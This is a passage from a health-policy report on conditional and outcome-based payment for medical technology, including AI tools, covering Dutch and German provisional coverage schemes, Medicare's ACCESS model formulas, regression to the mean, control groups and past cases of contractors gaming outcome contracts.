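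That could mean payers choose devices well. France's post-registration studies admit only devices that officials already expect to improve on the alternatives, and Drummond and colleagues report that none of these schemes ended in withdrawal. But if 22 out of 24 devices really work, there is less reason to study them. If the AI tool in the worked example had a 22 in 24 chance of success, the study would save the health service an expected £1 million by catching the rare failure, less than the £2 million it costs. So payers are either studying products they are already nearly sure of or keeping some that don't work.

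A study can improve coverage without ending it. Some schemes narrowed the group of eligible patients or changed the conditions of use, and the value-of-information example does not count the benefit of such changes.

The interviews suggest that withdrawal is also hard. Participants scored 13 possible challenges from 0 to 5. Those whose countries ran CED for drugs but not devices scored withdrawing an ineffective device at 4.5 on average, the highest for any challenge. Those with device schemes scored it at 3, which tied with fixing the decision rule in advance as that group's highest score. Most of the schemes had no such rule. The payer collected the data and then decided in its usual way, which left room for a manufacturer, hospitals and patients to argue for keeping the device whatever the results were.

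### Dutch schemes with terms set in advance

The Netherlands was the exception. Before a scheme began, the parties signed an agreement, called a covenant, that fixed how effective the device had to be and covered what would happen if it fell short or the data were too poor to judge.

The Dutch did withdraw coverage of renal denervation, a procedure that destroys nerves around the kidney arteries to lower blood pressure. They paid for it conditionally from 2013 to 2016, and coverage ended in 2017 after the National Health Care Institute concluded that the evidence was not good enough. Over the same period they tested procedures that dissolve or remove clots in stroke patients. The institute concluded that these worked, but coverage began only at specialised hospitals that met its quality standards. One withdrawal doesn't prove that the covenant was responsible. The Dutch schemes also paid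 only for patients in a study, so fewer hospitals had come to depend on the procedure.

Under a Dutch scheme without such terms, which ran from 2006 to 2012, hospitals used expensive drugs for four years while collecting data. Of the 12 medicines that reached the four-year assessment, 11 needed an extension, according to a review cited in *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025).

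The scheme that replaced it in 2019 is much stricter. It accepts medicines for rare diseases and those that European regulators have authorised on limited data. The company must apply jointly with an independent research institute, the doctors' association and a patient organisation. The company pays for the data collection, and the research institute analyses the results. Everyone signs an agreement that includes an exit strategy and a plan for ending use of the medicine, and officials check progress every year.

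Strict terms appear to put companies off. The institute expected two medicines a year, but by April 2025 only six had entered or were about to. It invited the makers of four others to apply, without success. One company said that collecting data on Dutch patients was not worth the time and money when it already had to run studies for the European regulator.

No medicine has yet completed the regular procedure, so nobody knows whether the institute would use the exit plan after a bad result. Two cancer drugs took a special route and gained ordinary coverage after 22 months. The maker of another medicine stopped producing it. Ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease, left the scheme in April 2025 because it lost its European authorisation. The scheme had stopped taking new patients after the regulator's first negative opinion in 2023, but let existing ones continue until the final decision.

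### Germany's apps on prescription

Germany has applied provisional payment to software on a much larger scale. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps for conditions such as depression, tinnitus and back pain, and the statutory health insurers must pay for them. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices reviews each app within three months, checking its data protection, its technical quality and whether it has a "positive care effect", meaning a medical benefit or another improvement in care that matters to patients.

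A lower-risk app without proof of that effect can join the list provisionally. Its maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to provide the proof. If the maker doesn't, the institute should remove the app. Higher-risk apps need proof from the start.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the insurers' national association, reported on everything listed between September 2020 and the end of 2025.

| Route onto the list and status at the end of 2025 | Apps |
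|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 |
| Provisional, later confirmed | 34 |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 |
| Provisional, still under study | 10 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 provisional apps with a decision, the institute removed 32%, compared with a withdrawal rate of at most 8% in the European device schemes. It also narrowed the approved use of about one in five of those it confirmed. The legal deadline probably explains much of the difference, since an app is removed if its maker fails to provide proof, and no one has to argue for its removal. Software is also easier to withdraw than a surgical procedure, because the insurer can stop issuing activation codes and no surgeon or expensive equipment is left unused.

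Provisional listing also produced trials. According to the *DiGA-Report 2025* (2026) from the app makers' association, Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung, the makers of all permanently listed apps submitted randomised controlled trials. By contrast, four of Medicare's 27 therapies had no study.

The deadlines have slipped, though. Decisions on provisional apps took 20 months on average. In the worked example, extending the study from 12 months to 20 would lower the value of provisional coverage from £6.5 million to £5.5 million.

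The German scheme handles money much less well than evidence. The maker sets the price for the first year, whether or not it has any proof, and these prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077. A negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month, but insurers can't negotiate it until the provisional period ends, so they keep paying the maker's price and claim back the difference later.

An app costs €552 on average at first and €227 after its price is reset. At those prices, insurers can reclaim the €325 difference for a patient who started in month 18, but nothing for one who started in month 6. If the institute removes the app for lack of proof, they can usually reclaim the full €552 for the patient who started in month 18, but still nothing for the one who started in month 6.

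GKV-Spitzenverband calculates that insurers paid €56 million more during apps' first years than they would have at the average negotiated price, and they can't recover it. They overpaid another €63 million in later months, which makers are supposed to return. Nine makers had filed for insolvency by the end of 2025, and more than €25 million in repayments for removed apps is at risk.

The worst case is sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraine. It joined the list provisionally in October 2022 at €690, and the institute removed it after 24 months because it had not shown a benefit. The maker went to court, and a judge ordered the app back onto the list while the case continued. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and a higher court's ruling took the app off the list in January 2026. Insurers may lose over €10 million on this app alone.

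The insurers want negotiated prices from the first day and an end to provisional listing. Their own figures support the first demand much better than the second. Of about €400 million spent on all apps, only about €8 million was unrecoverable first-year spending on apps that later failed. That seems a modest price for testing 50 products, 34 of which worked. BVMed, the medical device industry's association, calls the insurers' conclusions one-sided and blames some of the difficulty on opaque or very high evidence requirements.

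Negotiated prices may reflect a going rate more than measured benefit. The 40 agreed prices, a few of them for slightly different periods of use, all fall between €185 and €260, although the makers had charged between €204 and €2,077 for the same apps. Apps for such different illnesses are unlikely to be so close in value. Maximum prices limit what some makers can charge before a price is negotiated, but apps that rely mainly on AI are exempt.

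Since 1 January 2026, German law has also provided for part of the negotiated price to depend on results. Under a draft regulation from 2025, makers would regularly report how long and how often patients use the app, how satisfied they are and how healthy they feel. The first reports would be due in April 2027. Insurers and makers both think this reporting would add bureaucracy without producing any new knowledge.

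Their criticism of the proposed measures is fair. Many people with back pain or depression improve over three months anyway, and the reports would have no comparison group to show how many. An app's maker could also earn more by sending reminders that increase use without improving anyone's health.

### Does conditional coverage ration care?

Critics of CED in the United States argue that it denies patients products that regulators have already found safe and effective. The clearest evidence is from Zeitler and colleagues, who found that four of the 27 therapies had no approved study or registry. Medicare therefore nominally covered these therapies, but almost nobody could get them. One was home oxygen for cluster headaches, which patients waited ten years for. Another was a class of Alzheimer's drugs that had only just entered the programme, so its lack of a study is weaker evidence of this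 problem.

Even where a study exists, patients can join only at participating hospitals, which do much of the data collection. CMS stresses that participation is voluntary, but a patient who can't afford the treatment any other way has little choice.

CMS replies that CED generally widens access, because it applies only to products that would otherwise fail the "reasonable and necessary" test and that Medicare would not cover for anyone. The Watchman, a heart implant that lowers the risk of stroke, missed the main goal of its first trial, and Zeitler and colleagues think it might not have survived without CED.

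Supporters and critics of conditional coverage are both right, but they compare it with different alternatives. It gives some patients a treatment they would not get under refusal, and everyone a better chance of learning whether the treatment works, but it withholds the treatment from most of the patients who would get it under ordinary coverage. In the worked example, paying only for study patients means the others lose £0.5 million of expected benefit in the first year, which is a reasonable loss to accept to avoid a bad tool. If the tool had a 22 in 24 chance of working, they would lose about £3.4 million from the same delay, and the critics would have the better argument.

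CMS's reply fails where no study exists, because conditional coverage then amounts to a refusal that nobody has to justify. Payers could prevent this by announcing conditional coverage only once a study has a sponsor and funding. If no sponsor comes forward within, say, a year, the payer should either fund the study itself or make an ordinary coverage decision on the evidence it has.

### Rules that make withdrawal credible

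The payer should set the required effect and the consequences of each possible result in a contract that everyone signs before the first payment, as the Dutch did for devices. The contract also has to cover inconclusive data, because a manufacturer who can expect an extension whenever the data are poor has little reason to collect good data.

Coverage should then end on a set date unless the payer renews it. Medicare instead keeps a condition in place by default until someone reopens the decision. The contract can allow one extension, up to a maximum length, for a stated reason such as slow recruitment.

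The price during the study should be close to what the payer would pay for a proven product. If a maker insists on more, the payer can put the difference into an account that the maker doesn't control. With Germany's average prices, the maker would receive €227 per patient and the account would hold €325 until the decision. Insurers would then not lose the money in the account if the maker became insolvent. The same rule should apply during a court case, so that a maker gains little by prolonging it.

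Payers also have to keep the old way of working available. If a breast screening service lets half of its radiologists go while it tests AI reading, it can't return to two readers per mammogram if the results are bad. The service could begin in a few units, sign short contracts and keep enough staff in the other units to reverse the change. People also come to depend on software. METR found that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A payer that doubts it could withdraw a tool should pay for it only for study patients, even though others have to wait.

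The payer needs a plan for people who are already using a product when it fails its trial. For example, the payer might let current pupils finish the school year with an AI tutor but enroll no new ones. Telling pupils the plan at the start is fairer and makes a campaign to keep the tool less likely.

Finally, the contract should cover new versions. When the maker of a heart monitor already under study in France brought out a new model, the authorities required the company to supply data to the same study. France also runs a single registry for all cochlear implants, which every new manufacturer must join. AI vendors release new versions far more often, and each release should join the existing study with its date and version number recorded. Otherwise a vendor whose tool is failing can release an update, call it a new product and ask for another two years of provisional payment.

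## Designing a payment that depends on results

Coverage with evidence development ends in a single decision about a product. After a favorable decision, the vendor has little financial reason to keep looking after its patients well. An outcome-based contract gives the vendor that reason by adjusting its fee each year to the results of its own patients.

Medicare began paying this way for technology-supported care on 5 July 2026, under a voluntary ten-year test called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions). It pays organisations to manage chronic conditions with tools such as coaching apps, connected blood pressure cuffs and AI-guided exercise, under a physician's oversight. CMS doesn't require them to use AI and mostly lets them choose how to provide care. PHTI counted more than 150 participating organisations. CMS has published its rates, targets and formulas,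 so anyone can calculate what a vendor would earn for good work, poor work or no work.

### How ACCESS calculates the fee

The formula comes from CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. A later document, CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, sets the rates and targets up to December 2027.

| Patient's condition | First year | Each later year |
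|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or two of: abnormal cholesterol, excess weight, prediabetes | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or artery disease | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | No payment |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

Medicare pays 80% of these amounts. The patient owes the other 20%, which a vendor can waive if it does so for all its patients. For a patient with high blood pressure, Medicare's part of the first-year fee is $288. CMS pays $24 a month for six months and withholds the remaining $144 until the year ends.

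CMS then counts successes. A patient is a success only if the vendor reports every required measurement on time and the patient meets every target. Patients who drop out count as failures, but those who move away or lose eligibility don't count at all. The vendor's payment is

share of full fee = success rate ÷ 50%

with a maximum of 100% and a minimum of 50%. A vendor that succeeds with 40% of its patients earns 80% of the fee, so it loses $57.60 per patient and receives $86.40 of the $144. The most a vendor can lose for poor outcomes is the half that CMS has withheld, so it never has to refund the monthly payments for that reason. It could lose its place in ACCESS, however, because CMS can remove vendors that perform badly.

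CMS makes a separate adjustment for duplicate care. If a patient in the pain programme gets a new physical therapy evaluation from someone else, Medicare pays twice for similar work. CMS calculates the share of a vendor's patients who received no such service elsewhere and cuts the fee if that share is below 90%. At 80%, the vendor earns 80 ÷ 90, or 89%, of the fee. The cut can't exceed 25%.

CMS applies only the larger of two cuts, one for poor outcomes and one for duplicate care. A vendor that has lost 20% for poor outcomes can therefore let up to 28% of its patients get duplicate care without losing more money. If its success rate is below 37.5%, no amount of duplicate care reduces its payment further. Adding the two cuts together, up to the amount withheld, would avoid this.

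The later document also replaces the original plan's quarterly payments with monthly ones. It keeps the threshold at 50% for every vendor until the end of 2027, although CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a threshold that rises with each year of participation.

### What one more success is worth

Suppose a vendor has 100 patients with high blood pressure. Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional one raises Medicare's payment by 2% of $28,800, or $576. Below 25 or above 50, an additional success adds nothing to the payment.

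Vendors can easily fall into the lower range because a patient must meet every target. Suppose a vendor treats patients who have high blood pressure, high cholesterol and obesity. If 70% reach the blood pressure target, 70% the cholesterol target and 40% the weight target, and these results are independent, only about 20% meet all three. The formula gives 39% of the fee, and the minimum raises it to 50%, so the vendor earns as much as one with no successes. In practice, patients who meet one target are more likely to meet the others, so the share meeting all three would be somewhat higher.

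CMS wanted to attract vendors, and the minimum payment protects them from ruin. A better way to protect them would be to pay less per success but over the whole range of results. CMS could also give partial credit for a patient who meets two of three targets.

### What a vendor can earn for doing nothing

ACCESS measures most patients against their own starting point. This seems fair to vendors whose patients are very ill, but it rewards them for improvement that would have happened anyway.

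A blood pressure reading depends partly on the patient's usual level and partly on chance factors, such as a bad night's sleep or a badly placed cuff. A very high first reading is more likely than others to have been raised by chance, so the patient's next reading tends to be lower even without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

Suppose true systolic pressure (the higher number in a reading) averages 140 among eligible patients, with a standard deviation of 12, and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 9. Real differences between patients then account for 12² ÷ (12² + 9²) = 0.64 of the variance in readings. For a patient first read at 160, the best estimate of the true level is 140 + 0.64 × 20 = 152.8. A later reading will vary around 152.8 with a standard deviation of about 11.5, so there is a 40% chance it will be 150 or lower.

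The request for applications gave a 10-point fall as its example of a target. If that were the only target and each measurement were a single reading, a vendor whose patients had all started at 160 could do nothing and still meet the target for 40% of them, earning 80% of the fee.

The actual rules reduce the role of chance. The request for applications already required each blood pressure value to be an average of at least three readings, and the later document raised the target to a 15-point fall. A final pressure below 130 also counts as a success.

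| Readings averaged each time | Untreated patient falls from 160 to 150 or lower | Untreated patient falls from 160 to 145 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40% | 25% |
| Two | 25% | 11% |
| Three | 17% | 5% |

With three readings, the tougher target cuts the idle vendor's success rate from 17% to 5%. Without the minimum payment, the vendor's share of the fee would fall from about a third to 10%. With the minimum, it receives 50% under either target, so the tougher target doesn't reduce its income. The vendor would still have to send quarterly readings and attest every month that it was providing active care.

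The figures for two and three readings assume that the errors are independent, which is optimistic if the vendor takes all three readings in one sitting. A patient who slept badly will have three high readings. If 70% of the error variance comes from the day and 30% from the individual reading, averaging three readings taken together lowers the chance of a 15-point fall only from 25% to 20%. Averaging readings from three different days would lower it much more.

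The windfall also depends on where patients start. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) gives examples of patients starting at 152, 140 and 126. With three independent readings, their chances of success without any change in care are about 3%, 8% and 60%. The patient at 126 only has to stay below 130. CMS pays the lower, later-year rate for patients who start with every measure on target, but it pays the full rate if another clinician referred them. Vendors therefore have some reason to look for easy cases.

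The timing rules add another chance to succeed by luck. Vendors can report final blood pressure up to 90 days before the year ends and up to 60 days after, and a later rise does not cancel an early success. If a vendor measured an untreated patient on five occasions in that period and reported the first good result, the chance of succeeding by luck would rise from 5% to about 16%. CMS can check device logs, but setting the date of the final measurement in advance would be simpler.

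### Paying for the difference from a control group

CMS already has most of what it needs to remove these windfalls. It randomly assigns 10% of the people who try to join an ACCESS programme to a control group. They keep their ordinary Medicare care but can't join that programme for 12 months. CMS will compare the two groups to decide whether ACCESS as a whole improves care or saves money, but it does not use the control group to set any vendor's payment.

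Doing so could change which vendors earn the most. In this invented example, vendor A's patients are easy to treat and vendor B's are not.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who meet the targets | 45% | 35% |
| Similar patients who would meet them anyway | 25% | 5% |
| Improvement the vendor causes | 20 points | 30 points |
| Share of the fee under ACCESS | 90% | 70% |
| Share if a 30-point improvement earns the full fee | 67% | 100% |

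A vendor that did nothing would earn nothing on average from the second formula, whatever made its patients improve, including causes that better measurement can't remove. For instance, people who sign up for a blood pressure programme may have recently decided to take their pills.

The difficulty is noise. If vendor A has 900 patients and 100 controls, the 95% confidence interval for its 20-point improvement runs from about 11 points to 29, so its payment could be anywhere from 36% to 97% of the fee. CMS should therefore pool the controls across all vendors. With 10,000 controls, it could accurately estimate how often patients with a given starting point succeed without a vendor, and subtract that rate from each vendor's success rate.

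CMS would also have to get the control group's blood pressure measured at the start and end of the year. Medicare claims seldom contain these readings, and CMS assigns patients to the control group when a vendor checks their eligibility, before the vendor has to submit any starting measurements. If measuring 10,000 controls cost $100 each, the total would be $1 million, about 4% of Medicare's first-year fees for the 90,000 blood pressure patients outside the control group in a 90:10 split. That seems cheap, though some controls would refuse, and those who agreed might be unusually careful about their health.

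CMS may shrink or drop the control group in later years if the evaluation no longer needs it. If payment depended on the controls, CMS would need to keep a small randomised holdback every year. The same approach may suit general-purpose AI models.

A payer without a control group can at least correct the starting measurement. With three readings, the best estimate of the true level of a patient first measured at 160 is 156.8. Requiring a 15-point fall from 156.8 would cut an untreated patient's chance of success from 5% to under 2%.

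PHTI reached a similar conclusion about comparators in July 2026, after a workshop with health systems, insurers, developers and federal officials. Its first principle is that payment for clinical AI should reduce the long-term cost of care, and payers should judge value against what the health system would have achieved without the AI. The second is to pay for results and guard against overuse, for instance by withholding part of the fee or lowering the price over time. The third is to start with a high price and lower it as evidence accumulates. ACCESS withholds half the fee and pays for results, but it doesn't compare those results with what would have been achieved without the AI when it calculates what each vendor earns.

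### Withhold or clawback

With a withhold, the buyer keeps part of the fee until it has checked the results. With a clawback, it pays in full and asks for money back if the results are poor. In principle, the two can produce the same final price.

Buyers rarely enforce clawbacks as written, according to a January playbook on performance-based contracts that drew on interviews with more than 50 employers, insurers, vendors and advisers (PHTI, 2026). The two sides argue over the results. One insurance executive told PHTI, "I've never seen a clawback that wasn't contentious." Any shortfall usually becomes a discount on future invoices instead of a refund. That discount is of little use to a buyer that wants to leave a bad vendor.

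With a withhold, the vendor has to collect the money, and it also has the strongest reason to produce good data. But the delay costs the vendor money. If ACCESS's $144 arrives nine months late on average and the vendor borrows at 12% a year, the interest is about $13 per patient, or 4.5% of Medicare's fee. With a clawback, the buyer risks not getting its money back. If a failing vendor owes $144 per patient and has a one in five chance of being unable to pay, the buyer expects to lose about $29 per patient. Germany's health insurers face this problem with insolvent app makers. A clawback may be fine for an established company with plenty of cash, but a withhold is safer for most start-ups.

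PHTI recommends paying the vendor a modest monthly fee for each engaged patient and a larger amount later if results are good. Its template for high blood pressure suggests a split of 30% and 70%. To count as engaged, a patient must complete an initial assessment, have a starting blood pressure reading within 15 days of joining, and use the service at least three times a month for three months.

Paying only for engaged patients avoids paying for people who download an app and forget it, but it changes whose results count. Suppose 1,000 people enrol, 400 become engaged and 240 reach the target, all of them engaged. The success rate is 60% among engaged patients and 24% among everyone who enrolled. Engaged patients might also have done well anyway, like the keen pupils who answered the most questions on Medly. ACCESS is stricter because it keeps dropouts in the calculation. A buyer using the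 PHTI template could pay the monthly fee only for engaged patients and still base the performance payment on everyone who enrolled.

The playbook does address the need for a comparison. It warns that the sickest patients may show more regression to the mean, and describes a regional insurer that gives a product to some randomly chosen members and uses others as controls. It also advises against contracts based on financial savings unless the buyer can compare users with closely matched non-users. Few employers can make that comparison. Large insurers have actuaries and claims data, but smaller buyers often rely on the vendor's own figures. Those buyers should at least insist on a right to audit, as some employers in the playbook do.

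Contracts of this kind are already common. In a survey of 321 people who buy digital health products, most employers and insurers made vendors' payments depend on clinical and financial outcomes (Gleeson, 2026, *Employers increasingly tie digital health payments to outcomes, PHTI survey finds*).

### Luck and small panels

When a vendor has few patients, its success rate is a noisy measure of its quality. Because ACCESS never pays more than the full amount, the noise also lowers the average payment. A vendor whose true success rate is exactly 50% receives less than the full amount in an unlucky year but no extra in a lucky one.

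| Patients assessed | Average share of fee if the true success rate is 50% | Chance of the full fee if the true success rate is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 91% | 24% |
| 100 | 96% | 3% |
| 500 | 98% | Almost none |

Two equally good vendors can therefore expect different incomes because one is small, and a small, mediocre vendor gets the full fee about a quarter of the time. CMS makes the problem worse by assessing vendors every six months, so a vendor that enrols 100 patients evenly over a year will have about 50 in each assessment.

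PHTI suggests setting a minimum number of engaged patients, and the buyer could make no performance payment below it. This protects the buyer from paying for results that are due to chance, but a small vendor with excellent results would lose most of its fee. Pooling two or three years of results would be fairer. The buyer could also pay small vendors a fixed rate until they have, say, 200 completed cases.

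Paying for the average fall in blood pressure, compared with the control group, would also give a more reliable result from the same number of patients. ACCESS counts a 14-point fall as a failure and a 15-point fall as a success, which discards most of the information in the readings.

### How much of the fee to put at risk

ACCESS puts half the fee at risk, the PHTI template suggests 70%, and some vendors advertise that they will risk all of it. Economists have a standard way to think about the choice, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed in 1987. The buyer pays a fixed amount plus a share of the benefit it measures, in dollars. The best share is

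share = 1 ÷ (1 + r × c × σ²)

Here σ² is the variance in the measured benefit due to luck and measurement error, r is the vendor's dislike of risk, and c is how quickly the vendor's costs rise as it tries to produce more benefit. If producing a benefit of e dollars costs c × e² ÷ 2, a vendor that keeps a given share of the benefit will work until e = share ÷ c. A bigger share gets more work out of the vendor but also exposes it to more risk, and the buyer's fee has to include r × share² × σ² ÷ 2 to compensate the vendor for that risk. The formula gives the share beyond which the extra effort is no longer worth the added risk.

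For example, a vendor that would produce $500,000 of health benefit a year if it kept the full value has a c of 0.000002. If its r is 0.000005, it would give up about $100,000 to avoid bearing the full risk of a benefit that typically swings by $200,000.

| Typical swing in measured benefit (σ) | r × c × σ² | Best share |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| $200,000 | 0.4 | 71% |
| $400,000 | 1.6 | 38% |

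The highest justified total fee equals the expected benefit. At that price, the proportion of the fee to put at risk equals the best share. At a lower price, that proportion should be higher.

Nobody will know r and c precisely, so the formula is more useful for comparing contracts than for setting a percentage. A large company can absorb a bad year, so its r is small and more of its fee can depend on results. If the vendor in the last row of the table disliked risk one-tenth as much, its recommended share would be 86% instead of 38%. Small medical practices are less able to absorb a bad year. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, argues that CMS is adding financial risk faster than many practices can build the data systems they need to manage it. Software should suit high-risk contracts better than staff-heavy services do, because serving one more patient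 costs little. CMS gives this low marginal cost as a reason such contracts are becoming more practical.

The formula assumes that the vendor can raise the measured benefit only by producing real benefit. If the vendor can also raise it by choosing patients or retaking readings, a high share will reward those practices too, and the buyer should lower the share or fix the measure.

Regression to the mean is predictable, so it doesn't add to σ², and reducing the share of the fee at risk is the wrong response. The buyer should instead subtract the expected improvement before paying. A vendor that offers to put 100% of its fee at risk may be confident in its product, or it may have noticed that the chosen measure tends to improve by itself.

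### Whether the rates are too low

Many vendors were unhappy with the fees. Axios reported that digital health insiders were "underwhelmed" by a rate of $7 per patient per month. That is close to the lowest rate, $7.50 a month for a later year of depression or anxiety care, while first-year fees are between $15 and $35 a month. RACmonitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms* also described new scrutiny from organisations considering whether to join.

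The complaint has some merit. If a vendor waives the patient's share, $288 pays for less than five hours of a nurse's time at $60 an hour, before the cost of the cuff and the software. Only half of that money is certain. ACCESS vendors also can't bill Medicare separately for other care they give the same patients. PHTI expects this billing rule to keep traditional clinics out, and it expects the low rates to push new companies towards automation.

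CMS may want exactly that. But the payer also has to consider what the results are worth, as well as vendors' costs. Five years of blood pressure care cost $1,080 per patient, or $1.08 million per 1,000. On the earlier assumptions about blood pressure and strokes, an average fall of 4 points more than the control group's would prevent about 2 strokes per 1,000 patients, at roughly $500,000 per stroke avoided. With a fall of 15 points, the cost is about $154,000 per stroke. Preventing heart attacks and replacing other care would lower both figures, and older patients have more strokes to prevent. Still, if the true effect is small, the rates are already generous.

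Results from the control group should settle much of this argument, but CMS is expanding ACCESS before it has them. Vaidya (2026), in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, reported that programmes for heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use and quitting tobacco will start in spring 2027, and that CMS will extend the payment period for bone, joint and mobility conditions. Landi (2026), in *CMS extends ACCESS model to more chronic conditions*, reported that officials also want other payers to align with ACCESS, and PHTI notes that insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar model by 2028. The first patients will not complete their 12 months until July 2027, so CMS will be running eight programmes before it has a full year of results from any of the first four.

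## How outcome-based contracts have performed and been gamed

Governments signed outcome-based contracts for medicines, job placement and hospital care before ACCESS, some of them more than twenty years ago. The results have mostly been disappointing, for fairly consistent reasons.

### Refunds for medicines that don't work

In 2002 NICE declined to recommend beta interferon and glatiramer acetate for multiple sclerosis, because they cost too much for the benefit they were likely to bring. The Department of Health and the manufacturers then agreed that the NHS would supply the drugs and record the disability of more than 5,000 patients over ten years. The companies would lower their prices if the drugs slowed disability too little to keep the cost at £36,000 per QALY.

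Every eligible patient could have the drugs, so the scheme had no control group. Analysts compared the treated patients with untreated patients whom doctors in London, Ontario, had followed years earlier. In 2009, seven years after the scheme began, Boggild and colleagues reported in the BMJ that the treated patients had become disabled faster than the Canadian records predicted. Taken literally, this meant the drugs did harm. The scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to change any price, and the NHS kept paying the same prices.

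Part of the problem was the comparison. In the Ontario data, disability could only stay the same or get worse, whereas British patients' scores went up and down. Later analyses used untreated patients from British Columbia and found that the drugs slowed disability, though the estimated size of the effect depended heavily on the statistical model. The health economist James Raftery called the scheme a costly failure in 2010. The scheme helped build up specialist clinics, but a randomised control group in the first few years would have shown far more about the drugs' effect.

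The Velcade scheme of 2007 was much simpler. Velcade treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose cells release a protein that doctors can measure in the blood. The NHS paid about £12,000 for four cycles of treatment. If the protein had not fallen by at least half, the manufacturer refunded the cost in cash or free stock. The refunds brought the cost per QALY down to about £21,000, and NICE approved the drug.

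The protein is a surrogate outcome, so the NHS could still pay in full for patients whose lives the treatment did not extend. But its level seldom halves without treatment, so almost none of the successes would have happened anyway and the payer can manage without a control group. A payer would need one for blood pressure, where regression to the mean produces many false successes.

Italy has used refunds on a larger scale since the mid-2000s. Doctors enter each patient in an online registry before the hospital pharmacy can dispense the drug, and later record whether it worked. Depending on the agreement, the company refunds all or part of the cost for patients who don't respond, or discounts the first doses for everyone. Garattini and colleagues calculated in 2015 that refunds came to only about 3% of spending on the drugs covered. Perhaps most of the drugs worked, but a refund also depends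 on a doctor reporting a failure, and a doctor who wants to continue the treatment has little reason to report one. In 2013 Italy tried a "success fee" for pirfenidone, a lung drug. The maker supplied the first months free and was paid only for patients who did well.

Most payers prefer a plain discount. Efthymiadou (2022), in *Health technology assessment criteria as drivers of coverage with managed entry agreements*, studied cancer medicines approved between 2009 and mid-2018 in Australia, England, Scotland and Sweden. Of 163 agreements between payers and companies, 136 were purely financial, 10 were purely outcome-based and 17 combined the two. Sweden had 7 of the 10, and Scotland had none. Payers were more likely to choose outcome-based agreements when they doubted the clinical evidence or the disease was rare. However, ten contracts are too few to estimate these effects precisely.

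A discount often makes sense. If both sides know that 40% of patients respond, a 60% discount costs the payer the same as full refunds for the other 60%, and nobody has to file a claim. An outcome-based contract is worth the trouble when the response rate is uncertain or when the company can affect it, for example by helping doctors choose the right patients. Sellers of AI tools can often affect how well their tools work, so the case for these contracts is stronger for AI tools than for most drugs.

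### Choosing easy cases in the UK Work Programme

From June 2011 the British government paid companies and charities to move long-term unemployed people into work. It paid a small fee for each new client, which it cut to zero by 2014. The remaining payments depended on the client staying in work, usually for six months, or three months for people who were harder to help.

Officials knew contractors might concentrate on the easiest clients, so they created nine payment groups. The most a contractor could earn ranged from about £3,800 for a young jobseeker to about £13,700 for someone who had spent years on sickness benefits.

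The UK's Work Programme, which paid contractors for getting people into lasting jobs, did not work well. The National Audit Office reported in 2014 that about 11% of clients on the main sickness benefit had held a job long enough to trigger a payment, half the 22% that officials had expected. Results for easier-to-help groups were similar to those of earlier programmes. Contractors had also cut their planned spending on the hardest-to-help clients from £1,360 per person in their bids to £630.

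Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose £1,000 of extra help raises a sick client's chance of lasting work by 5 percentage points. At a fee of £13,700, the contractor expects to earn £685 from that help, so it loses money. The fee would have to exceed £20,000 for the help to be profitable. If £200 of help raises a young jobseeker's chance by 10 points, the contractor expects to earn £380 at a fee of £3,800 and makes a profit. The return depends on how much the help raises a client's chance of work, but officials based the fee mainly on the type of benefit the client claimed.

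The payment groups were also crude. In *Support for all in the UK Work Programme?*, Rees, Whitworth and Carter argued that clients within a single group differed so much that contractors could still favour those closest to work. Those clients remain the most profitable in their group whatever price the buyer sets.

Buyers can detect whether a vendor is neglecting hard cases by comparing its spending and contact time on easy and hard cases with what it promised. An AI tutoring company paid for each pupil who passes a test might have its staff spend their time on pupils just below the pass mark, and its pass rate alone would not reveal this.

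### Better scores without fewer deaths

In 2003 Medicare began a six-year test of hospital bonuses with Premier, an alliance of American hospitals. About 250 hospitals reported on their care for five conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia. For each condition, the best tenth of hospitals received a 2% bonus and the next tenth 1%. Most measures recorded whether staff had followed recommended steps, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack.

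Lindenauer and colleagues reported in 2007 that scores at the Premier hospitals rose over two years by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than at similar hospitals that only published their results. But patients at the Premier hospitals were no more likely to survive. Jha and colleagues (2012) compared deaths within 30 days among more than six million patients at 252 Premier hospitals and 3,363 others. The death rates were 12.33% at the Premier hospitals and 12.40% at the others at the start, and 11.82% and 11.74% after six years.

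The bonuses were small, and the other hospitals also had to publish their scores, which may have pushed them to improve. A larger bonus might have done more. But the score was a surrogate for survival, and most hospitals already gave aspirin to most patients, so raising the score further could save few lives.

### Neglecting what the contract does not measure

A contract can also make unmeasured work worse, as Holmström and Milgrom explained in 1991. Their multitask argument applies even when luck plays no part and the buyer measures one result perfectly.

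Suppose a vendor's nurses have two tasks in a blood pressure programme. They adjust medication to lower patients' readings, which the buyer measures, and they watch for the dizziness and falls that stronger medication can cause, which the buyer doesn't measure.

1. An hour costs the vendor the same whichever task the nurses spend it on.
2. On a flat fee, the vendor does a reasonable amount of work anyway, say 6 hours a week. It earns the same however it divides them, so it follows the buyer's wishes and spends 3 on each task.
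3. If the buyer pays for lower readings, each hour on medication earns money and each hour spent watching for falls costs money. The vendor raises its total to 10 hours and spends them all on medication.

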